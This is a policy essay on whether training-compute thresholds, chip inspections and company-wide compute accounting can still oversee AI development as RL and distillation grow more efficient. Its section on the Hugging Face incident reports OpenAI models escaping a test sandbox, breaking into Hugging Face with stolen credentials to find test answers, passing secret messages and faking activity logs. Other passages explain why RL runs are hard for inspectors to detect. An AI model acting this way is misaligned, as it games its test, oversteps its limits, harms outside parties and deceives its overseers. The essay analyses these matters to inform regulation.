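Whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable has limited importance for regulation. A base model with a 2% success rate gives about one right answer in 50 attempts, and the user needs a way to recognise it. Users can often check answers in mathematics and code, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon could not safely test 50 protocols. A rise from 2% to 60% would therefore make the model more dangerous even if RL had added no new ability. Choosing the most common answer is a poor substitute for checking. When DeepSeek did this with 64 attempts by GPT-4o on each problem, the model's AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

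The dispute does suggest a limit on what cheap runs can add. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the developer has to generate about 1,000 rollouts for each success, and over 99% of groups of eight contain no success and so give no training signal. A long run can work up to such problems by training on easier ones first. A run with a small budget will mostly improve performance on problems the base model already solves fairly often.

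### Distillation as a cheaper route

A small developer may not need RL if it can distill a model already trained with it, which means fine-tuning another model on that model's outputs. DeepSeek used R1 to create 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, with no RL. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of RL and compared the result with a distilled version of the same model.

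| Benchmark | Qwen 32B after RL | Qwen 32B after distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation probably took less compute too. DeepSeek trained on the 800,000 examples two or three times, using 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The RL run generated and trained on 512 rollouts per step, using 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If examples and rollouts were equally long, RL took roughly three to four times as many operations as fine-tuning. The gap in chip-hours would be wider, because fine-tuning needs no rollouts. Creating the examples with R1 adds somewhat to distillation's compute, but a developer who obtains them ready-made avoids this step.

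A small developer may therefore benefit less from more efficient RL than from access to a strong open-weight teacher model. Critics who worry about cheap reasoning models would have much the same worry if RL had not become cheaper since R1's release. But distillation alone does little to push a student model past its teacher, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and larger RL runs. Developers can also combine the two methods. DeepScaleR's developers started with a distilled model and used RL to add 14 points, which was the cheapest sequence in any of these examples.

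### Experiments that would show how far a cheap run can go

The published runs differ in base model, task, method and cost, so they don't show how much capability a given amount of RL adds. A direct test would start with several open-weight base models that have known pre-training compute and no reasoning training. Researchers would train copies of each model with RL, using 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of its pre-training FLOP. They would fit the curve of Khatri and colleagues to the shorter runs and check whether it predicted the longest. With the same compute, they would train one more copy by distillation and another by further pre-training, which would test the claim that RL adds more capability per operation. Khatri and colleagues name scaling laws that cover pre-training compute, model size and RL data as the natural next step.

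The tests would have to include subjects not covered in the RL training, because a gain confined to competition mathematics matters much less for regulation than one that spreads to biology or hacking. Every model would answer under the same token limit, then again under a much higher one, to show how much of the gain depends on longer reasoning. The researchers would also give each base model thousands of attempts at the problems that only the trained version seemed able to solve.

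The amount of RL needed for large gains on dangerous tasks matters most for compute thresholds. If RL using 1% as much compute as pre-training raised scores on those tasks nearly to the ceiling, regulators could no longer judge from a base model's FLOP count what people can make of it, and would have to test open-weight models after trial fine-tuning. If gains stayed small until RL reached a large share of pre-training compute, most developers able to produce large gains would have to report a noticeably higher compute total.

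## Whether the most capable models still need the most compute

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept that cheap RL runs help small developers catch up, as long as the best models still come from the largest training runs. Anthropic's 2026 account of its own models is the strongest evidence so far that this is not always the case.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. According to IT之家, some of the models below that threshold advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

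Developers usually keep these figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a competitive downside. He also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals and that the 10^25 threshold it favours would therefore probably affect it more than most of them. Both points make the statement more credible. But Anthropic also had a reason to advertise its efficiency, because it had just listed its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

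A regulator would need much more detail than IT之家's account provides. It gives no compute total for any model and does not name the models below 10^26. "Most" also implies that some models were above 10^26, and those could include the most capable.

The account does not explain how Anthropic counted either, and near a threshold the counting method can determine whether a model exceeds it. Suppose a model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 6 × 10^25 of RL, and the developer generated two tokens for every one it trained on. For each parameter, every trained token then required 4 FLOP for generation and 6 for training. The model's full total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold, but a developer that left out generation would get 8.6 × 10^25, below it. A model distilled from a larger, unreleased one could also have a low total if only its own compute is counted.

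McCandlish also did not say how the compute was divided between pre-training and RL. The algorithms he credits could have improved either one, so his statement is evidence about efficient training in general but only weak evidence about RL in particular.

### How large the leading training runs are

Four days earlier, David Sacks objected to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and put leading models at roughly 10^27. EconoTimes names no models and gives no source for the figure. The table shows what runs of these sizes involve, based on the European Commission's assumption that H100 chips reach half their peak speed and on a rental price of $3 an hour.

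| Training compute | H100 chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 million | $17 million | 2 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 57 million | $170 million | 24 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 570 million | $1.7 billion | 8 months |

If Anthropic's models below 10^26 FLOP matched rivals' models at 10^27, Anthropic's methods would be more than ten times as efficient. With efficiency tripling each year, that would be a lead of about two years, which seems unlikely in an industry where engineers often change employers. The two men were more likely describing different things. Sacks may have meant only the largest runs, or may have included compute that developers use on experiments before the final run.

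Epoch AI's estimates fall between the two figures. In May 2026 it placed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 above 10^26 FLOP. It estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which is about 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP at half of peak speed and less than 10^27 even at full speed. If Sacks's figure is right for final training runs, it must describe newer models, for which outsiders have few reliable numbers.

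None of the three was a Claude model, which fits McCandlish's statement. His statement casts doubt on Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027. If other leading developers can keep their runs as small as Anthropic's, fewer models will exceed that threshold.

In an earlier example, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, from that February, despite being the better model. OpenAI published neither total, so the conclusion rests on outside estimates. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more. A developer that finds a better use for its compute may need a smaller training run for one generation, then scale up the new method in the next.

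### Why cheaper answers do not mean cheaper training

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. That is much steeper than the general trend, which would give a drop of about 47-fold in 18 months.

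These figures measure the price of using a model, which can fall while training compute rises. Suppose a developer replaces a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, with a model half that size trained on 40 trillion tokens. Generating a token now takes half as many operations, but pre-training compute rises from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and crosses the European threshold. Prices also fall when chips improve, when a model needs fewer tokens to answer, or when a company accepts a smaller profit. A regulator who divided a FLOP threshold by 13 each year would therefore be adjusting it for changes in price rather than changes in the training compute that models need.

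The trend does strengthen Ord's argument about compute used at deployment. After a year, a user with the same budget can buy about 13 times as many answers of the same quality, and so can make many more attempts at a difficult task.

### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish says reliance on the 10^26 threshold kept an important incident outside the law. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face revealed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. On 21 July (the date given in a California State Assembly hearing paper), OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released.

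According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, and confined them to an isolated environment. Their only route out was an internal service that fetched software libraries. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, so they broke into it, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

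METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents, which were copies of the models working on tasks, left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

Representative Ro Khanna blames reinforcement learning (RL) for the incident and wants a federal institute to regulate it. The behaviour fits that explanation, since RL can reward a model for passing a test no matter how it passes. But the behaviour doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used for RL.

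### Why California's law did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. That threshold depends on what happened in an incident and is separate from the compute threshold. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

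A developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days only if it is a "critical safety incident" and involves one of the developer's frontier models, to which the 10^26 threshold applies. The text that AGORA reproduces defines a critical safety incident in four ways.

| SB 53's definition | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No reported death or injury |
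| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the law sets the scale at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) | No reported harm on this scale |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

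The law's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED suggests when it writes that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the fourth definition, which covers deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and KQED notes that nobody told the models to leave the test environment. If they faked activity logs to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, one could argue that the test was not meant to produce this deception. The state would still have to find that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow also gave his answer before METR and Redwood Research published their report in late August.

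The state read the definition of an incident as excluding the hack regardless of how much compute the models had used, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would not have made a difference. McCandlish could still be right that the 10^26 threshold would also have excluded the hack, but only if all the models involved fell below it. OpenAI has not published the total training compute for GPT-5.6 Sol, and McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic does not know other developers' figures.

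SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the model escaped after 8 × 10^25, the company would already be a frontier developer, because the law counts the compute the developer intends to use. The model would arguably not yet be a frontier model.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, but did not ask it to change the compute threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would have covered the attack on Hugging Face if at least one of the models involved counted as a frontier model.

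That threshold may be a bigger problem for incidents at Anthropic, which disclosed similar escapes by its own models within days. If those models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as some Claude models were, SB 53 would not require a report, however much harm they did. The law only encourages developers to report critical incidents involving smaller models.

### What California's review proposed

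Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on the 10^26 threshold. After the hacks, the Government Operations Agency reviewed the state's AI safety laws with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

The state published the review on 18 November 2026. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the review recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting, requiring companies to have verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and letting the state order an immediate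 shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The announced recommendations address the definition of an incident more directly than they address the compute threshold. Expanded reporting would close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed only if the reporting duty also applied to the model involved. If taken literally, standards for "all AI companies" would remove the need for a compute threshold to decide who must meet them. But legislators may well want exemptions, since SB 53's findings state the goal of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

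In its yearly recommendations, California's Department of Technology must consider whether SB 53's definition of a frontier model still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If McCandlish's account is right, the current definition fails that test, because it leaves out some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53 (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law's effects for years.

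### How compute still limits developers

McCandlish's figures are for training particular models, but developers use most of their research compute on other work. If final runs took 9.6% of a developer's research compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a developer whose only final run took 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have used about 9.4 × 10^26 in total, close to Sacks's figure of 10^27. A developer could therefore need that much compute without training any model above the American threshold. The calculation is rough because the 9.6% is a share of spending and covers several models together.

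Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Khatri and colleagues used nearly three times as many chip-hours to compare ways of doing RL as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1, though the chips differed. Heim and Huang suspected that DeepSeek had also used a lot of compute to discover its own methods. An improvement that McCandlish attributes to algorithms may therefore also depend on a large supply of chips.

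McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. If AI agents take over more of that research, as he expects, they will need chips both to run on and for their experiments. They might choose experiments better than people do and so waste less compute, but a developer with more chips could also run more agents.

Hashim and colleagues mention a proposal to cap the percentage of a company's compute that it may use for research and development. Such a cap would restrict experiments that training thresholds don't cover. A company could still expand its research by buying more chips to serve customers, because the permitted amount would grow with its total compute.

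Chinese developers provide evidence about what happens when chips are scarce. Many of them had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

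Moonshot expects this delay but has not measured it, and it might be exaggerating the harm to argue against the rule or underestimating how well it could adapt. Still, a company that could replace most of its chips with better algorithms would have little reason to expect such a delay. The report is also consistent with Heim and Huang's view that chip controls slow developers down without stopping them. It doesn't specify whether Moonshot would use the missing chips for final training runs, experiments or serving customers.

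### Two claims about compute, and how to test them

It is now doubtful that the most capable models need a training run above 10^26 FLOP. If even one of the world's best models took less, a regulator cannot rely on that threshold to find them all. There is much stronger evidence that the developers of these models need a great deal of compute, because a company can use ten times as much on experiments as on the training run that the law counts. Controls on chips, or rules based on a company's total compute, can therefore still affect leading developers even when their models fall below a threshold for individual models.

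To test whether the most capable models still need the most compute, regulators would need each leading model's total training compute, counted the same way for every company. Developers would have to report the compute used for pre-training, RL updates, rollouts and private synthetic data separately, and name any larger model from which they distilled the released one. Regulators could then compare the totals with scores on common tests. For each possible threshold, they could work out how many of the 20 most capable models it would miss and how many less capable ones it would cover. The European Commission is well placed to start, since providers must notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and it can ask them for the details. It would also need data on strong models below that threshold, whose providers do not have to notify it.

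For the second claim, the useful figures are each company's total compute over a year and how it divided this among final runs, experiments and serving customers. Changes in supply would be a stronger test than the totals alone, because a rich company may buy more chips than it needs. If Chinese developers lose access to overseas chips, researchers could compare their release dates and test scores before and after with those of developers that kept their access. The comparison would have to account for the chips each company already owned, domestic replacements, and any simultaneous loss of access to American models for distillation. If developers that lost most of their compute still kept pace for several releases, the case that compute still limits them would be much weaker.

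## Whether regulators could still detect reinforcement-learning runs

The European and state laws depend mostly on developers to report their own training compute. A regulator that wants to check those reports, or find a developer that never sent one, needs other evidence. Most plans for collecting it are designed for very large pre-training runs, which take thousands of chips in one place for weeks. A reinforcement-learning run can be much smaller, and most of its computation resembles that of a model answering customers.

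### What monitoring was meant to rest on

Besides developers' reports, regulators could use cloud providers' records of who rents chips and for how long, and counts of the chips each company has bought. They could also look for large clusters, because pre-training needs closely connected chips that exchange intermediate results many times during each update. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second and a peak capacity of 10^20 operations a second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s.

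*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how inspectors could check training without trusting the developer. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would save a copy of the model parameters in its memory and record a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The developer would then have to supply a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and show that this training produced the saved parameters. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Governments would track chip sales so that no company could stockpile chips without inspectors knowing.

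The number of inspections depends on how much of a developer's chip time the forbidden training takes. Suppose it takes a share q of the chip time in a month, and a chip that takes part saves at least one incriminating copy with probability v. Inspecting s chips then catches the run with probability

1 − (1 − q × v)^s.

Shavit assumed one copy every ten days on average, which makes v about 0.95 over a month. If a developer with 100,000 H100s runs them at full speed and uses 10^25 FLOP more than a rule allows, q is about 3.9%, and inspectors need to examine about 62 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching the violation. If a more efficient method achieves the same result with a third of the FLOP, inspectors need to examine about 187 chips a month.

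Shavit estimated that in a world with ten million faster chips, 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could detect training runs of about 10^25 FLOP. If runs needed only a third as much compute, detecting them would take about 700 inspectors. Shavit expected better algorithms to increase the number of inspectors needed, but thought the runs of greatest concern would probably stay near the frontier and remain easy to detect. The proposal did not cover small training runs or the fine-tuning of existing large models. Policing those through chips would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit considered unacceptable.

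The European and state laws passed since then require neither saved copies nor chip inspections. However, Seferis and Fist concluded in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably use their records to detect customers who divide or alter their workloads to avoid regulation. This would help only with rented chips, and the largest developers also use their own.

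### Why an RL run is harder to recognise

Gholipour and colleagues point out that developers generate rollouts with the same inference engines (programs that run a trained model) that they use to serve customers. NVIDIA's Dynamo software distributes generation requests among many chips and connects to several open-source RL tools, which send it requests much as a customer's application would (NVIDIA, 2026). Someone who sees only a data centre's electricity use or rental records may therefore be unable to tell which chips are generating rollouts.

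The rollout chips also do not need to be near the chips that update the model. The eight rollouts of 10,000 tokens in the earlier example take up less than a megabyte, even with each token's probability included. The new parameters sent back are much larger, about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, but the software can send only the changes, in compressed form. Updating a large model still requires closely connected chips, but because rollouts often take most of the chip time, the part of the run that looks like conventional training may occupy only a small fraction of the chips.

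An auditor with access to the company's systems would still see clear differences between reinforcement learning and serving customers. A model that serves customers may keep the same parameters for weeks, while one that generates rollouts changes with every update or every few updates. Many rollouts also start from the same prompt, and their text goes to the training software. Shavit suggested saving copies of the parameters on inference chips too, which would show that the model was changing.

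Prime Intellect, a company that pools computing power from many suppliers, showed in May 2025 that an RL run can be spread around the world. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, contributors generated rollouts on their own chips while a trusted group of machines updated the model. The base model had already undergone a lot of RL, and the new run improved it only modestly. Prime Intellect had previously pre-trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, across three continents, but that run used only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

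For INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, the company went back to a single cluster, fine-tuning a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 512 H200 chips for about two months. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. These runs show that decentralised RL works, but they are weak evidence that a leading developer would choose it, since using a single suitable cluster avoids a lot of delay and failure. Developers do have a financial reason to move rollouts around. RLBoost, a research system from 2025, generates them on cheap cloud chips that the provider can reclaim at short notice, and a company could similarly use chips that its customers leave idle at night.

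Small size may be a bigger obstacle to detection than distance. The 512 chips DeepSeek used for R1 had about 1/200 of the computing capacity at which the executive order required companies to report a cluster. If a rule had banned the whole RL run and a company with 100,000 chips had done it anyway, inspectors would have had to check about 1,230 chips a month for a 90% chance of catching it. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 15 inspectors for one company.

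Low utilisation makes RL runs easier for regulators to detect, because a run at a tenth of peak speed uses ten times as much chip time as the same computation would at peak speed. Faster systems remove this advantage by making runs shorter or reducing the number of chips they need, so a random inspection is less likely to find them.

Ord adds that when developers use more inference in training, policymakers may learn less about what the most advanced models can do. A company can use a strong model internally to produce training data for the next one, without releasing either.

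### Accounting for all of a company's compute

Auditors would not need to pick out single runs if they could account for everything a company's chips do. Much of the work on this belongs to a debate about "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast AI capabilities advance. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, gives one of the more detailed accounts of what pacing would involve. Dean and Larsen both belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. A day after their paper came out, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would involve.

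Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, a company would log every workload in GPU-hours, along with the user, the type of chip, the time and, where relevant, the model and data. It would convert hours on different chips to a common unit and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the workloads by purpose. Every two weeks, it might publish the share of compute used for each purpose, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

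| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used in training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen class rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. They then divide internal inference by its effect, so rollouts that help train a more capable model count as capabilities compute, while those with little effect on capabilities can count as safety work. The log also records whether generated text, including text written for customers, is used in training. An auditor can therefore classify rollouts by how the text is used, so it matters much less that the chips behave the same way when serving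 customers.

It is still difficult to separate capabilities work from safety work, because the same RL run might teach a model to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count too much rather than too little. A broad definition is harder to get around, but it would discourage some safety research that also makes models more useful.

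Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to mislead the auditors, but they estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even then. How reassuring that is depends on what the percentage refers to. Suppose a company reports that 15% of its compute went to capabilities research. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, the true share could be 21%, which is 40% more research than the company reported. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. The estimate is also untested, because nobody has yet carried out such an audit, and Larsen and Dean write in a blog version of the proposal that they are not very confident in any particular detail.

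Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, stresses that auditors would have to verify how many chips a company has as well as how it uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* offers a rough outside check by estimating the computing capacity that five leading developers use. But even perfect accounts from those companies would leave out much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the five together probably used less than half of it at the end of 2025. A small developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model on rented chips would be outside the disclosure scheme, just as it would be outside a law based on company size.

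Anthropic has already tried a simple version of this accounting in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which includes a breakdown of its compute use. From 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute, and research carried out by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). A large developer can therefore produce such figures, but these are the company's own estimates for a single week, and an auditor might not arrive at the same ones.

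### More progress from each permitted hour

RL runs that use less compute do not make company-wide accounts of GPU use less accurate. If a company shortens a run, it logs fewer GPU-hours for that run and can log the saved hours under whatever it does next, so the total is still consistent with the number of chips it has.

The accounts do become a worse guide to progress as training becomes more efficient. GRESO halved the length of a run, which made room for a second run in the same number of GPU-hours. System savings have the same effect, and NVIDIA advertises Dynamo as a way to complete more training iterations within a fixed compute budget. A FLOP count would at least include the extra operations, but the GPU-hour count stays the same. GPU-hours are easier to audit, because an auditor needs to know only how long each chip was in use, but they also become less informative faster as efficiency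 improves.

A simple formula gives an idea of how quickly this could weaken a cap. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, including work done by AI, and C is research compute. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 15% leaves 23% as much as before. If labour stays the same, progress slows to about 51% of its former rate. Now suppose that better methods make every experiment three times as cheap, which has the same effect as tripling C. Progress returns to about 84% of the old rate while the company's reported share remains exactly 15%. With a 1.6-fold saving, it returns to about 63%. RL methods reduce the cost of only some experiments, so these figures overstate their effect. They also leave out the labour that a cap would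 remove, since AI agents that do research need compute of their own.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the permitted shares of compute according to measured capabilities. In one version, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Regulators would test the best models, including unreleased ones, and change the minimum shares if capabilities rose too quickly. This would correct for gains in efficiency without requiring anyone to identify their cause. But it would also have the drawbacks of capability tests, which compute accounting was partly meant to avoid.

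### Limits on algorithmic research

A cap on research compute would slow both the search for better methods and their use. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI very rapidly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also favours a hard cap on research compute over taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training.

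Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have wanted in order to use AI's help, which strengthens the case for a compute cap. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, compute requirements had doubled every year among innovations that needed substantial resources.

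The two findings are compatible, because many useful ideas may need only small experiments, and a company with more chips can still test more ideas. Prompt filters such as GRESO fit Barnett's description, since researchers developed them on models that fit on eight chips. A cap on a few large companies would not stop university groups from finding and publishing such methods, and the companies could adopt them immediately.

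Slowing research could also delay the benefits of more advanced AI, which the think tank IFP says include economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. IFP would move resources away from automated AI research only if it passed a risk threshold set in advance. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take compute for safety research from either its customers or capabilities research. In a case where full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking the compute from customers early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. But the regulator in Gan's model can delay each capability only for a limited time, which limits how much a slowdown can help.

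A slowdown can also make later progress more sudden. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China, which would pause software progress while both countries kept building data centres. If the deal collapsed, software would advance much faster because more chips would be available. Delaying only training runs could let developers save up better methods and use them all at once, a drawback Kaplan also saw in a perplexity limit. Lifland adds that rivals could steal those methods in the meantime. These risks don't rule out a cap, but they make a short or fragile one less attractive.

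Opponents also fear that limits on American companies would help China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and so has room to slow down. That argument is weaker for methods that save compute, because they would let China do more with the chips it has.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean consider another restriction, a deployment lag, which would let companies use only models above a certain age for AI research. They rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better and would ideally combine the two. A lag would limit how much help researchers get from the newest models, whatever those models cost to train, but auditors would still need records of which model runs on which chips.

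### A trial of company-wide accounting

A voluntary trial could test the auditing before any law depended on it. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it already produces some of the figures and announced in October that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. At least one other developer should take part, because a method that works with one company's software may fail with another's.

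The companies would log all their compute for three months, and two teams of auditors would classify the same random sample of workloads without seeing the companies' labels or each other's. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* recommends that inspectors start with the biggest jobs, but this could lead them to overlook small runs, so the sample should include many RL jobs, both small and large. The auditors would compare the logged total with chip purchases and electricity use. To test whether the 6% estimate holds when a company misreports its compute, a separate team would misreport a known amount with the company's permission, and the organisers would measure how much the auditors missed. The organisers should report the error both as a share of all compute and as a share of capabilities compute.

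The companies would also repeat some RL runs with an older and a newer method, using the same number of GPU-hours, and report the difference in test scores. If auditors classified rollouts correctly and found nearly all of the misreported compute, regulators could rely on the accounts to see how a company uses its compute. If the newer methods produced much larger gains from the same hours, regulators would need to adjust a cap based on those accounts frequently, and the size of the difference would help them decide how often.
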